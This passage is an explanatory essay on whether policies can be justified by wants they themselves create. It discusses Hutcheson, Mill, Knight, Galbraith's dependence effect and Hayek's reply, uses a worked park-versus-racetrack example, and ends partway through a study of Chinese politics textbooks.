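# Can a policy be justified by desires it has produced?

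## What is the difference between what moves people and what justifies an act?

An induced preference is one that a policy, or the people who run it, created and that the same policy satisfies. Schools, advertisers, churches and governments all shape what people want, and those in charge sometimes cite the resulting wants as grounds for continuing. They point out that the pupils value the curriculum, the customers buy the drink or the citizens like the new road. Philosophers and some economists have asked whether such wants can justify anything. The question matters in ethics because several theories judge acts by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and in political philosophy because many writers base the legitimacy of power on its acceptance by those who live under it. Both debates depend on an older distinction between what moves a person to act and what justifies the act.

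Suppose a woman opens her sister's diary because she wants to know whom her sister has been seeing. Her desire, together with her belief that the diary contains the name, fully explains the act, but doesn't settle whether it was right. Most people would say it was wrong, though they might reconsider if they learned that a former boyfriend had been threatening the sister and the woman feared he was back. The explanation is the same whichever judgment they reach. Stronger curiosity would have made her more likely to open the diary, but it wouldn't have helped justify doing so.

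### Reasons that favour, reasons that move, reasons that explain

Philosophers mark this difference by distinguishing kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, substantially revised August 2024) defines a normative reason, also called a justifying reason, as a consideration that favours an act and so helps to justify it, whether or not it moves anyone. Other reasons can outweigh it, so a normative reason for an act does not by itself show that the act is right. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought to keep quiet, even though the joke is still funny.

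A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. A finance minister might introduce a tax on sugary drinks, for example. The fact that the tax will reduce obesity in children is a normative reason for it, because it favours introducing the tax. If the minister introduces the tax for that reason, the same fact is also a motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. The normative reason for the tax still holds, but she is not acting on it, and her husband's business interest gives her, as minister, no normative reason to introduce the tax.

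Explanatory reasons can differ from both motivating and normative reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he broods on and would cite as his reason. But she is faithful, so the killing is explained by his belief that she is unfaithful, not by any actual infidelity. He has no normative reason to kill her, since there was no infidelity, and it is hard to see how infidelity could have favoured murder anyway.

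In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's usage, a desire moves people but is not itself a motivating reason, because people do not usually act in light of facts about their own minds. The woman with the diary thinks about the name she will find there and hardly at all about her curiosity. In everyday speech, "because I wanted to" is a good answer to why someone did something. The choice between these usages matters little here, as long as it is clear that a want can move someone to act without counting in favour of what she does.

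A want that moves someone to act may also count in favour of the act. On Jonathan Dancy's influential account, the distinction between what moves people and what justifies an act is between roles that reasons play, not between two separate sets of reasons. The fact that someone wants to see red squirrels can be a reason to visit the Isle of Wight, where red squirrels live. Some philosophers even hold that every normative reason rests on a desire. The distinction rules out inferring that there was something to be said for an act merely because a want moved someone to do it, but it does not by itself prove that wants never justify acts.

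Donald Davidson's view of acting for a reason plausibly explains why people are tempted to infer that what moves them also justifies what they do. He held that when someone acts for a reason, there is, from that person's point of view, something to be said for the act. A man who turned on every radio he passed, seeing no point in it, would hardly seem to be acting for a reason. Critics answer with cases such as the person who hits a broken appliance in a rage, knowing that it will do no good. But if Davidson was even roughly right, people will ordinarily take the considerations that move them to be good ones, wherever the underlying want came from, so their conviction is weak evidence that the want justifies anything.

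### Hutcheson's exciting and justifying reasons

Francis Hutcheson drew an early and much-cited version of this distinction in *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, the second treatise in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728). He was arguing against moral rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston, who held that a right act conforms to reason or truth and that people perceive this through reason.

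To work out what "conformity to reason" could mean, Hutcheson separated what makes us choose an act from what makes us approve of one. He thought the two must differ because we often do things we do not approve of and approve of things we fail to do. So a request for "the reason" for an act can be a request for either of two truths. An *exciting* reason is a truth that picks out the feature of the act that moves the person to do it. A lover of luxury, for example, pursues wealth because it buys pleasures. Hutcheson called a truth that picks out a feature that wins approval a *justifying* reason, such as the truth that risking one's life in a just war tends to preserve one's honest countrymen.

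Hutcheson then traced each kind of reason back to its source. A lover of luxury who is asked why he wants wealth can answer that it brings pleasure. If he is then asked why he wants pleasure, he has no further truth to offer, because an instinct moves him. Exciting reasons thus presuppose desires. Hutcheson argued that showing an act is well fitted to attain some end does not justify it, since the worst acts may be well fitted to theirs. A justification must concern the ends themselves. If someone says we should approve of the public good because God intends it, one can ask why we should approve of complying with God's intentions. If the answer is that God is our benefactor, one can ask why we should approve of complying with benefactors. He concluded that such answers must eventually rest on a *moral sense*, a natural capacity to feel approval of benevolence. The rationalists' account of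 virtue therefore makes sense only if people have this moral sense, which the rationalists had left out.

Scholars dispute how closely this distinction matches the modern vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* equates exciting and justifying reasons with explanatory and normative reasons. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, warns against reading exciting reasons as mere causes. He interprets them as facts that move a person insofar as she reasons well about how to get what she wants. That makes them instrumental reasons, which are now considered a kind of normative reason. The lover of luxury does have a good reason to pursue money, but only in the sense that money serves his purpose. Tilley also argues that the passage on exciting reasons is mainly a reply to Gilbert Burnet, a clergyman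 who had attacked Hutcheson's earlier book in the *London Journal* in 1725, and that it is not part of the argument against rationalism itself. His reading of exciting reasons seems better, since Hutcheson's own examples are all of means to ends. It also makes clearer that whether an act is a sensible way to satisfy a want is a separate question from whether to approve of it.

Hutcheson ties justification to approval, but approval is a fact about human psychology, just as desire is. John Balguy, a rationalist, objected in 1728 that this makes virtue arbitrary, since the Creator could have given people the opposite instincts or could reverse them at any time. Hutcheson's defence is that the moral sense belongs to human nature everywhere and that a benevolent God put it there. In the same volume he counts as natural, in one sense of the word, those inclinations not "brought upon us by our own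 Art, or that of others". His defence does not cover approval that somebody has manufactured.

### Mill on sanction and proof

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill discusses motivation and justification in separate chapters. He defends the doctrine that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that conduct should be judged by how far it promotes happiness.

Mill's third chapter is about the *sanction* of this standard, meaning the motives people have to obey it. External motives include the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure from other people or from God. The internal sanction is conscience, a painful feeling that attends a breach of duty, which Mill took to be the same whatever a person's standard of duty is. He believed that people acquire their moral feelings, and he conceded that training could give almost any idea, however absurd or harmful, the full authority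 of conscience if it started early enough and had enough outside pressure behind it. So a person who feels bound by a rule cannot tell from the feeling whether her teachers were right. Mill added that wholly artificial associations tend to dissolve when educated people analyse them, and that utilitarian morality would dissolve too if it had no natural basis, which he found in the desire to be in unity with other people. But even if this makes the feeling last, the feeling is still a motive and does not justify the standard.

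In the fourth chapter, which is about proof, Mill used desire as evidence. People prove that an object is visible by seeing it and that a sound is audible by hearing it. In the same way, he argued, the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people do desire it. Since each person desires his own happiness, Mill concluded that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together. To show that nothing else is desirable as an end, he argued that the other things people want for their own sake, such as virtue, money and fame, had become parts of their happiness.

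Readers have long objected that Mill's analogy between "visible" and "desirable" depends on an ambiguity. A visible thing is one that people can see, but a desirable thing, in the sense relevant to ethics, is one that they have good reason to desire, and the fact that they desire it doesn't seem to settle that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005) describes Mill's sentence as a principle of method, which suggests, more charitably, that he was offering a rule about evidence and not a definition of "desirable". On this reading, the argument is respectable, but desire is fallible evidence, as eyesight is. Someone who learns that a red lamp is lighting the room stops trusting her eyes about the colour of the wall. The analogy raises the question of whether a desire with a known cause calls for similar caution, although Mill did not ask it in this form.

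Mill did discuss acquired desires. He wrote that there is nothing originally more desirable about money than about a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people come to want it for itself because they associate it with the things it buys. He did not discount such desires because of their origin. His standard approves of them up to the point where they would do the general happiness more harm than good, and it requires the cultivation of a love of virtue. Yet near the end of the same chapter he remarked that what results from habit carries no presumption of being intrinsically good. He did not flatly contradict himself, because the remark concerns the will, which can persist out of habit after the desire behind it has faded. Still, he treats the products of training unevenly in these two chapters. He counts a trained desire as evidence of what is good but does not count a trained will, and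 he allows that a trained conscience might support almost anything.

### Wanting, benefit, rightness and justification

In his proof, Mill argues in a single paragraph from what each person desires to what is good for each person, and then to a criterion of morality. People make the same inference whenever they defend a policy by saying that it gives people what they want. This defence conflates four claims: that a person wants something, that getting it is good for her, that giving it to her is right, and that a policy of giving it has a justification that holds for everyone it affects.

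Requests for antibiotics show the difference between wanting something, benefiting from it, being right to provide it, and being able to justify a policy of providing it. A patient with a cold wants antibiotics, but they would not be good for her, because they don't work on viruses and may upset her stomach. Another patient has a mild bacterial infection and would recover sooner with treatment, but treating him would be wrong if the clinic had one course left and the next person in the queue had pneumonia. A third patient has slight signs of infection and is about to spend a month somewhere without a doctor. Giving her a course to carry may well be right. But a general policy of prescribing on slight signs breeds resistant bacteria, and the people who later catch them are harmed for the convenience of others. To justify the policy to everyone it affects, its defenders must be able to give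 those people a reason for it too.

Something can also be good for people, or justifiable to them, even though they do not want it. Small children do not want vaccinations that are good for them, and a government may be able to justify a tax to a man who would much rather not pay it.

Philosophers disagree about how distinct the last of the four claims is from the others. A utilitarian may say that a policy with the best total result is already justified to everyone, since each person's interests counted equally in the total. Others reply that a person who loses badly can accept that the total is correct and still ask what reason *she* has to put up with the loss. Even a utilitarian, however, needs further premises to get from the finding that people want a thing to the claim that it benefits them, and from there to the claim that it is right.

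### Some terms for preferences

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. "Want" and "desire" refer to an attitude to a single option, so someone can want both tea and coffee while preferring tea.

Suppose a city council closes half of the centre to cars. Before the closure, a resident prefers driving to work over cycling. Two years later she prefers cycling, and she would not have changed her mind without the closure. Her earlier ranking is her *original preference*, the one she had before the policy. Her later ranking is an *induced preference*, one produced by the policy that satisfies it. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. We cannot apply it to her case until we decide which of her two rankings to count.

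Her *stated preference* is what she says she prefers, for instance in a council survey. It can differ from what her choices suggest. She may tell the council that she prefers cycling and then drive four days out of five, perhaps because she wanted to please the person asking, or because her bicycle has a flat tyre. What she says and what she does are both evidence of how she ranks the options, and either can mislead.

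Whether a preference is induced depends on what caused it, not on when it arose. If the resident had taken up cycling after the closure because she moved to a flat near her office, the closure would not have produced her new preference. A learned preference need not be induced in this sense either. She might have picked up a taste for cycling from her grandfather, without any influence from the council. Calling a preference induced neither endorses nor criticises it. The definition applies whether she came to prefer the bicycle because two years of quiet streets showed her what cycling is like or because the council's posters made drivers feel ashamed.

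"Original" is likewise a relative term, and an original preference need not be innate or free from influence. A road-building programme thirty years earlier may have done much to produce the resident's old liking for the car, in which case that liking is also an induced preference relative to that programme.

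## Can a policy be justified by satisfying wants it has created?

The councillors who closed the city centre to cars could defend the closure by pointing to the residents who now prefer cycling. Companies defend their products in the same way when they say they only make what customers want. This defence looks weak if the closure or the company produced the preference, but it isn't obvious exactly what is wrong with it. The American economists Frank Knight and John Kenneth Galbraith made early attempts to explain the flaw.

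### Knight's doubts about wants as data

Economists usually take people's wants as given and ask how a society can best use its labour, land and machinery to satisfy them. Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, doubted that wants can serve as fixed data. Something that hardly changes over a week may change a great deal over thirty years, so an economist who studies the longer period has to treat it as a variable. Wants may be stable enough to explain what someone buys on a shopping trip, but Knight thought it is in their nature to grow and change, and he called them the most obstinate unknowns in economics.

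Economic activity helps change people's wants. Knight took an example from his fellow economist John Maurice Clark, who had observed in *Economics and Modern Psychology* (1918) that within a single firm "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy". Suppose a shoe company's advertisers persuade people in March that last year's shoes look dowdy, and its factory ships new ones in April. The April sales show that people want the new shoes, but not that anyone was short of shoes in February.

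Earlier critics, above all the economist Thorstein Veblen, had treated manufactured wants as an evil. Knight thought this was the right conclusion if satisfaction is the only good. On that assumption, no want is higher or lower than another, so the best wants are small and easy to satisfy, and anyone who talks you into an expensive one makes you worse off. He noted that Greek and Hindu thinkers had recognised long ago that suppressing a desire is more economical than satisfying it.

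But Knight rejected the assumption because he thought it misdescribed people. He wrote that they chiefly want "more, and better wants". Someone who signs up for a course on opera, for example, may not enjoy opera yet, but she wants to become a person who does. Most people also don't believe that one taste is as good as another. Knight remarked that the man in the street tends to think someone with the wrong tastes deserves contempt, or even a beating.

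Knight (1923), in *The Ethics of Competition*, applied these doubts to the market economy. Its defenders argued that free competition tends to put each resource where it adds most to total output, measured in prices. Knight accepted that perfect competition would work this way, but he denied that this was an ethical ideal. Prices depend on demand, and demand depends on what people like, how much money they have and what else they could buy. The economic system helps determine all of these, so demand is not an independent standard for judging it. Knight called valuation a vicious circle, in which prices and demand determine each other. He concluded that we should judge an economic order more by the wants it generates and the characters it forms than by how efficiently it satisfies existing wants.

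Knight illustrated the gap between price and ethical value with a bottle of old wine that sells for as much as a barrel of flour. The example mixes a complaint about the distribution of money with a complaint about tastes, and only the second bears on induced preferences. The wine may be expensive simply because rich people can pay for it, and the complaint about distribution would stand even if nobody had influenced anyone's taste for wine.

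In a footnote he called it a serious fallacy to condemn all creation of wants, since people have artificially created most of the desires that set them apart from animals. Anyone who condemned advertising on principle would also have to condemn most of education. Whether creating a want is good or bad depends on the want. But he judged business unfavourably. He thought firms cared more about changing people's wants than about how they changed them, so they presumably made whichever changes were cheapest, and it is easier to corrupt human nature than to improve it. He supported this last claim only with traditional moral teaching and his own impression of modern marketing.

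Knight made a parallel point about rivalry as a motive. He granted that competition is very effective at getting people to do things, but questioned whether those things are worth doing. Rivalry may drive people towards worthless ends as effectively as towards valuable ones, just as a chess player strains to capture pieces that have no value outside the game. The same is true of advertising. A good campaign can get a thousand people to queue overnight for a telephone, but the length of the queue measures how well the campaign moved them, not whether the telephone is worth having.

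To judge an economy by the wants it generates, we need a way to tell good wants from bad ones, and Knight offered little help. He admitted that we can criticise one end only by using another as a standard, and that we have to take that standard as given. He thought that criticising wants, like criticising literature, has no rules beyond using good judgement. In the 1923 essay he relied on what he took to be the common-sense ideals of modern Christendom. But people learn those ideals from a culture that their economy has helped to shape, so judging the economy by them may be circular too. His negative point survives this difficulty, because even if we have no idea how to rank wants, we can see that a company does not pass an independent test by meeting a demand it created.

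### Galbraith's dependence effect

The best-known statement of the argument is in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958). Galbraith was attacking the belief that a rich country needs to produce more consumer goods as urgently as a poor one. Common sense suggests that wants become less pressing as people get richer. Defenders of the belief could reply that nobody can compare a person's feelings at different times, so nobody can prove that the hunger he felt when he was poor hurt more than the envy he now feels of his neighbour's new car. Galbraith found this implausible but conceded that he couldn't refute it. He based his objection instead on the origin of the wants: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

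Galbraith asked readers to imagine a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If he did nothing to bring the demons on, we should applaud any effort to find the goods that relieve him, however odd they are. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

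Galbraith thought that modern production resembles the case of the cultivated demons, and he described two ways it creates wants. The first is emulation. When a family buys a car, the neighbours start to want one, so every increase in consumption creates further wants. He cited John Maynard Keynes, who had said that people's need to keep up with others may be insatiable, because it rises with the general standard of living. The second way is more direct. Producers pay for advertising and salesmanship, whose central function, according to Galbraith, is to create new wants. He called this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the *dependence effect*.

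He supported the claim about advertising by citing the size of advertising budgets. A later edition of the book puts total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, with the caveat that not all of it goes into creating wants. Firms also advertise to win customers from rivals, or to tell people about a product they would have wanted anyway had they known of it. The budgets show that firms expect advertising to be profitable, but we can't tell from them how many wants it creates.

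Galbraith also argued that contrived wants can't be very urgent, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This argument is separate from the one about the origins of wants, and weaker. Knight had pointed out that people will starve or freeze before they adopt the ordinary diet and dress of another group, and that they regularly risk their lives for things they learned to care about. An addict's craving can be as hard to bear as hunger, even if he would never have felt it without a dealer giving him the first dose. If only urgency mattered, a campaign would justify itself whenever it created a strong enough want. The argument about origins avoids this problem because it applies to created wants whether they are strong or weak.

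Galbraith's objection in *The Affluent Society* applies only when the process that satisfies a want also produced it. He allowed that wants may have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and that one can still make an admirable case for a society that seeks to satisfy them. For example, a man might long for a gold-plated bath because he saw one in a gangster film as a boy, but the plumber who installs it did nothing to create that want. Galbraith's concession rules out reading the book as an attack on conspicuous consumption in the manner of Veblen, though an article on Econlib suggests that many readers liked it because they read it that way.

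His conclusion about welfare was modest too. He said we can no longer assume that a society with more goods and more wants is better off than one with fewer of both, but he did not claim that it is worse off. Its welfare may be the same, he said, since the extra goods may only satisfy the extra wants.

### The circularity argument

Galbraith's central thought becomes easier to test when its premises stand apart. Call it the circularity argument:

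1. The want that a policy's defenders cite exists only because of the policy.
2. A want can be the need that called for a policy only if people would have had that want without the policy.
3. Therefore, the want that the defenders cite is not the need that called for the policy.

The first premise is a causal claim that needs to be established case by case. The second is the main philosophical claim, and the shoe company example shows why it is plausible. If the company advertises the new shoes and then supplies them, people have a want and can satisfy it. If it does neither, people don't have the want, so they aren't left with an unsatisfied one. People have an unsatisfied want only if the company advertises the shoes and then fails to supply them. The want therefore gives the company a reason to supply the shoes once it has advertised them, but no reason to advertise and supply them rather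 than do neither.

A defender of the company might reply that having a want and satisfying it is better than never having the want. This is sometimes true. A man whose daughter drags him to the opera, and who ends up loving it, has gained something. But if a company secretly puts itching powder in people's clothes and then sells them ointment, its customers gain nothing, even though they can completely satisfy their new want. Since the opera-goer and the customers have both acquired a want and satisfied it, something else must make him better off, presumably something about opera, such as the pleasure it gives or the worth of the music. The defender has therefore replaced the original defence, that the policy gave people what they wanted, with the claim that it gave them a want worth having, and the mere existence of the want does not show that it is worth having.

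The argument also allows for people who want to change their desires. The opera course produces the woman's desire to hear *Tosca*, but she already wished that she could enjoy opera when she signed up. So when people want better wants, as Knight said they do, a teacher can appeal to that earlier wish without circularity. An advertiser rarely can, since few people wish to become dissatisfied with the shoes they own.

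The argument also does not exclude all wants that arise after a policy begins. A council may build a school for children who have not yet been born. They will need schooling whether or not the council builds the school, so their need can help justify building it.

The first premise says "only because of the policy", but it is unclear how much counts as the policy. If two soft-drink companies would each have created a taste for cola without the other, either can truthfully say that people would have wanted cola without its own campaign. But people would not have wanted it if neither company had advertised, so the two together cannot cite the taste as the reason their industry was needed. Emulation produces a similar result on a larger scale. If a car maker is only responding to the envy that another maker's cars have aroused, its own defence isn't circular. Clark's remark was about a single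 firm, but Galbraith was discussing production as a whole, and a defence that works for each producer may still fail for all of them together.

Galbraith wrote as if his argument needed a much stronger claim than the first premise. He said that wants must be "original" with the individual to be urgent, and Friedrich Hayek replied that most wants do not originate with the individual. The circularity argument requires only that the want would not exist without the policy. It therefore doesn't apply to the taste for cycling that came from a grandfather, even though that taste isn't original in Galbraith's sense. Bernard Williams later applied a similarly limited test to political power, holding that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

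### A park or a racetrack?

A town of 1,000 residents has one vacant site, which its council could turn into a park or a racetrack. For now, 700 residents prefer the park and 300 prefer the racetrack. The backers of each project are considering a publicity campaign, and we assume everyone knows what the campaigns would achieve.

| | Prefer the park | Prefer the track |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 700 | 300 |
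| Campaign for the track | 50 | 950 |
| Campaign for the park | 850 | 150 |

If residents see the campaign for the track and then get the track, its backers can point out that 95 per cent of residents have the project they prefer. The park's backers can say the same of 85 per cent if residents see the campaign for the park and get the park instead. Either project would have the support of a large majority by the time it opened.

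The circularity argument applies to part of each majority. Assume that neither campaign drives away anyone already on its side. Of the 950 residents who would end up preferring the track, 300 preferred it already, and the other 650 would prefer it only because of the campaign. The backers cannot justify the campaign and the track as a response to those 650 preferences. Likewise, 150 of the park's 850 supporters would prefer it only because of its campaign, while the other 700 would have preferred it anyway.

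The circularity argument is only that certain induced preferences cannot play a particular part in a justification, so the original 700 to 300 preference for the park does not settle the matter. To conclude in favor of the park, we would also need a rule for choosing when preferences change, and there are several competing rules. The 700 may also love parks because of an earlier council's campaign.

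### The symmetry argument

The table suggests a different objection to the track's backers. They could have run a campaign for the park instead, and they would then have been able to boast of a large majority for the park. Call this the symmetry argument:

1. The means that would produce a want for one policy would, if people used them on behalf of a rival policy, produce an equal want for the rival.
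2. If each of two policies would have equal support from the want that its own campaign produced, those wants do not favour either policy over the other.
3. Therefore, the want that a campaign would produce is no reason to choose one policy over the other.

The second premise rests on the idea that a reason to choose one option over another must depend on a difference between them. If a restaurant gives a free dessert with every main course, the dessert may be a reason to eat there, but it is no reason to order the fish rather than the lamb. Similarly, if a majority will come to favor whichever project the town promotes, that support is no reason to promote one project rather than another.

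The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed a similar problem in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), his study of how a society might combine its members' preferences into a single ranking. He assumed that the decision process does not alter people's values, but acknowledged that Veblen, Clark and Knight had called this unrealistic. If the method of choice can change people's values, he warned, it becomes much harder to say what it means for one method to be preferable to another. For example, if residents of a town that holds referendums come to prefer referendums, and residents of a town with an elected mayor come to prefer mayors, their approval would not help a new town choose between the two systems.

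Balguy's complaint about Hutcheson's moral sense and Mill's concession about the trained conscience both rely on the idea that if a process would have produced approval of almost anything, the approval it produces does not support one thing over another.

The first premise is often false. A skilled publicist might persuade a town to want a park or a racetrack, but she probably couldn't make people want a sewage works next to the primary school. If people shown the same sort of publicity for both projects come to want the park but still reject the sewage works, we learn something about the projects from their response. We learn less from a want the more easily the same process could have produced the opposite one.

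Strictly speaking, the first premise is also false in the town, because the track would end up with 100 more supporters than the park. Each project would have a large majority, so having one doesn't favour either of them, but the track's backers could still appeal to the difference. Whether they should depends partly on its cause. If the difference exists only because they hired a better advertising agency, it reflects the agency's skill, and the park's backers could close the gap by hiring the same agency. If the two campaigns are equally good and people warm to racing more readily, the symmetry argument doesn't show that the difference is irrelevant, but a separate argument would be needed to show that the project with the larger induced majority should be built.

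The circularity and symmetry arguments do not always apply to the same cases. If a tobacco company defends itself by saying that it satisfies cravings it has created, the circularity argument applies, but the symmetry argument does not, because the company has no similar means of making people crave a life without cigarettes. The reverse is true if a newspaper owner with no stake in either project tosses a coin and campaigns for the track because it comes up heads. The council can cite the wishes of the 950 residents who want the track without circularity, because it had no part in the campaign and they would want the track whatever it did. But if the coin had come up tails, the newspaper would have campaigned for the park and won a large majority for that, so the size of the majority is poor evidence that the track is the better project.

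### What the arguments leave standing

Neither argument shows that the track is a bad idea. It might bring two hundred jobs to a town that badly needs them, or it might ruin the sleep of everyone who lives nearby. These effects count for or against the track regardless of how publicity has changed people's preferences. The 650 converts may even be right, and may have preferred the park only because they had never seen a horse race. The fact that a campaign changed their minds neither proves nor refutes this.

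Induced wants may still matter once people have them. Galbraith compared economists who overlook the creation of wants to a humanitarian who keeps asking passers-by for money for hospital beds, but refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. This comparison does not show that induced wants should be ignored. The injured pedestrians need beds, and it would be wrong to turn them away because of how they came to need them. But their injuries do not justify the doctor's driving, or the whole arrangement in which he injures people and the hospital then treats them.

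The same is true of the town, though much less is at stake. Once the campaign for the track is over, 950 people want a track, and many will be disappointed if the council builds a park. Their disappointment may be a reason to build the track now, but it was no reason to run the campaign. Similarly, a woman who has promised to feed her neighbour's cat has a reason to feed it, but the fact that she would have this reason was no reason to make the promise.

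If the council always builds whatever most residents want on the day it votes, every promoter has an incentive to campaign first and ask for permission once the wants exist. So the council may have good grounds for a rule against counting wants that a project's own backers have created, even though the rule will sometimes disappoint several hundred people who by now sincerely want a racetrack.

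## If nearly all wants are learned, does the argument prove too much?

A rule against counting wants that a project's own backers created seems sensible for a racetrack, but applied generally it could exclude almost every want. Hardly anyone would want a piano, a novel or a hot shower if nobody had ever supplied one. If the wish for a racetrack doesn't count because of its origin, the wish for a piano may not count either, and an argument with that result is presumably mistaken somewhere.

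Hayek, an economist and leading defender of free markets, raised this objection in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961), a short reply to Galbraith's *The Affluent Society*. He thought the whole book rested on one bad inference.

### Learned wants and important wants

Hayek began by agreeing with Galbraith that people do not come up with most of their wants on their own. He thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things, even in the most primitive cultures. He also accepted that nobody would want these things in a society where nobody provided them.

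Hayek argued that wants can be learned and still be urgent or important. He applied the opposing reasoning to literature. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek could hardly have acquired his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow without their books. So in literature, as in Galbraith's formula, the process that satisfies the want also creates it. If that made a want unimportant, literature would be unimportant, and so would music, painting and most of what people have achieved. Hayek also noted that schools employ writers to help give children a taste for books, and asked whether this was a reprehensible case of a producer creating wants.

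Hayek thought the desire to keep up with the neighbours, which Galbraith had emphasised, accounted for only a small part of what people learn to want. In his view, most goods appeal to us because they produce feelings we would not know without our culture, and other people's example is often just a source of information. Someone who sees a neighbour's washing machine may envy it, or may notice that the neighbour no longer has to wash clothes by hand. Hayek added that even a pure desire for status doesn't show that someone has met all their important needs. He recalled Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. Their choice may have been misguided, but it didn't show that they had more money than they could use.

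Hayek also accused Galbraith of ambiguity. Galbraith wrote that wants "depend on" production, or are its "fruits", and that production "creates" them. Hayek thought these phrases implied that producers determine what people want. Every producer tries to influence customers, but his success also depends on his rivals, the customers' friends and much else, and each customer can still choose among the competing offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what people will want, but he didn't believe that any producer could.

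### How much of Galbraith's argument survives

Galbraith invited the first part of this reply by requiring urgent wants to originate with the person who has them. Hayek is right that a want can be both learned and important. A pianist who injures her hand may want to play again more than she has ever wanted a meal, though she would never have wanted to play if nobody had built a piano.

Galbraith's main target, though, was wants created by the process that satisfies them. Hayek's literary example is a want of this kind, so the circularity argument does apply to it, but this doesn't undermine the case for literature. When Austen published *Sense and Sensibility* in 1811, she could not have justified doing so by saying that the public longed for it, because nobody had heard of it. She could have said that people enjoy stories and that this was a good one, and neither claim depends on a want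 that her book created. The circularity argument rules out only the first defence. Hayek's example refutes anyone who infers that a want is worthless because production created it, but the circularity argument doesn't contain that inference.

In the most damaging line Hayek quotes, Galbraith writes that the utility or urgency of a contrived demand, "ex contrivance, is zero". Hayek took this to mean that contrived wants have no value. But "ex" can also mean "without", as when a share trades ex dividend. On that reading, Galbraith was saying that the demand would have no urgency if nobody had contrived it, which is close to the circularity argument and hard to deny. His claim that contrived wants can't be very urgent goes further and is difficult to defend.

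A detergent manufacturer can likewise defend his product on its merits, for instance by saying that clean sheets are pleasant and scrubbing is dull. But the economists Galbraith was attacking had hoped to avoid such arguments by taking people's wants as given. So they lose more than novelists do when neither can appeal to created wants, because novelists never relied on that appeal.

Hayek also thought Galbraith's argument served to justify coercion, with the state taking people's income and spending it on purposes Galbraith approved of. The circularity argument doesn't support such coercion. If a company can't justify making detergent by citing a want it created, it doesn't follow that a government would spend the money better. A government that creates demand for its own services also faces the same objection.

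### Influencing a want without determining it

Hayek's point about determination needs a separate answer. Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian economist, made a stronger version of it in *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, part of his treatise *Man, Economy, and State* (1962). He argued that advertising cannot create wants at all, because each person must adopt for himself the ideas he acts on. He also asked how Galbraith, alone among consumers, had resisted the advertisements and written a book denouncing them.

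But something can be necessary for a result without guaranteeing it. A dropped match doesn't determine that a forest will burn, since the fire also needs dry grass and wind, though the forest might not have burned without the match. Similarly, the 650 residents who came to prefer the racetrack may all have thought about it carefully and made up their own minds, but they would not have preferred it without the campaign. The circularity argument requires only that a want depend on a producer in this way, even if the producer couldn't determine it, so Hayek should have conceded more.

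Determination matters more to the symmetry argument, which works only to the extent that publicists could have made people want something else just as easily. Rothbard made a better point here. If companies could create demand for whatever they had made, he observed, the large sums they spend on finding out what customers want would be wasted, and no company with an advertising budget would ever go bankrupt.

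He also complained that Galbraith gave no standard for telling created wants from legitimate ones. The circularity argument does provide a test, which is whether people would have the want without the policy that satisfies it. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the same town with and without a campaign, but economists have looked for situations that come close to that comparison.

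### Changed beliefs, changed purchases and changed wants

Suppose a woman switches to a new kitchen cleanser after seeing an advertisement. She may have learned that it works without rubbing, remembered the name when she was in the shop, or come to believe that a cleanser ought to be blue, which she had never cared about before. Her purchase is the same in each case, but only the third involves a new want for something other than the product itself.

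The cleanser examples come from Rothbard, who used them to distinguish between satisfying an existing want better and inducing a new one. He thought businesses mostly did the former because it was cheaper. If he was right, the circularity argument often has little effect. The maker of the no-rub cleanser can say that people already disliked rubbing, and this defence isn't circular, even though nobody wanted his particular brand until he advertised it. The maker of the blue cleanser has no earlier want to cite. Rothbard expected Galbraith to reply that advertisers had created the dislike of rubbing too.

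So evidence of influence is not enough to show that wants were induced in the sense that matters most here. In a study, people may change their beliefs about something, or buy more of it, while their underlying wants stay the same.

### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government replaced its high-school politics textbooks, starting in different provinces in different years. Officials were open about wanting to shape pupils' political views. The new books described the government as subject to the rule of law, taught a "socialist" form of democracy under the leadership of the Communist Party, and warned that markets left to themselves lead to waste, instability and unfair distribution.

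In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered introduction of the textbooks to estimate their effect. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates from 29 provinces at Peking University. Two students from the same province who had started high school a year apart could have studied entirely different textbooks. The economists measured how attitudes differed between such year groups, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces where the books had not changed. This removes the effect of lasting differences between provinces and of any general drift in young people's opinions.

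Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The typical shift was about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, which is modest next to the ordinary spread of opinion among students but not trivial. According to VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, a summary of the research, students' belief about how democratic China is moved by about 25 per cent of a standard deviation, while having parents in the Communist Party made a difference of only 10 per cent.

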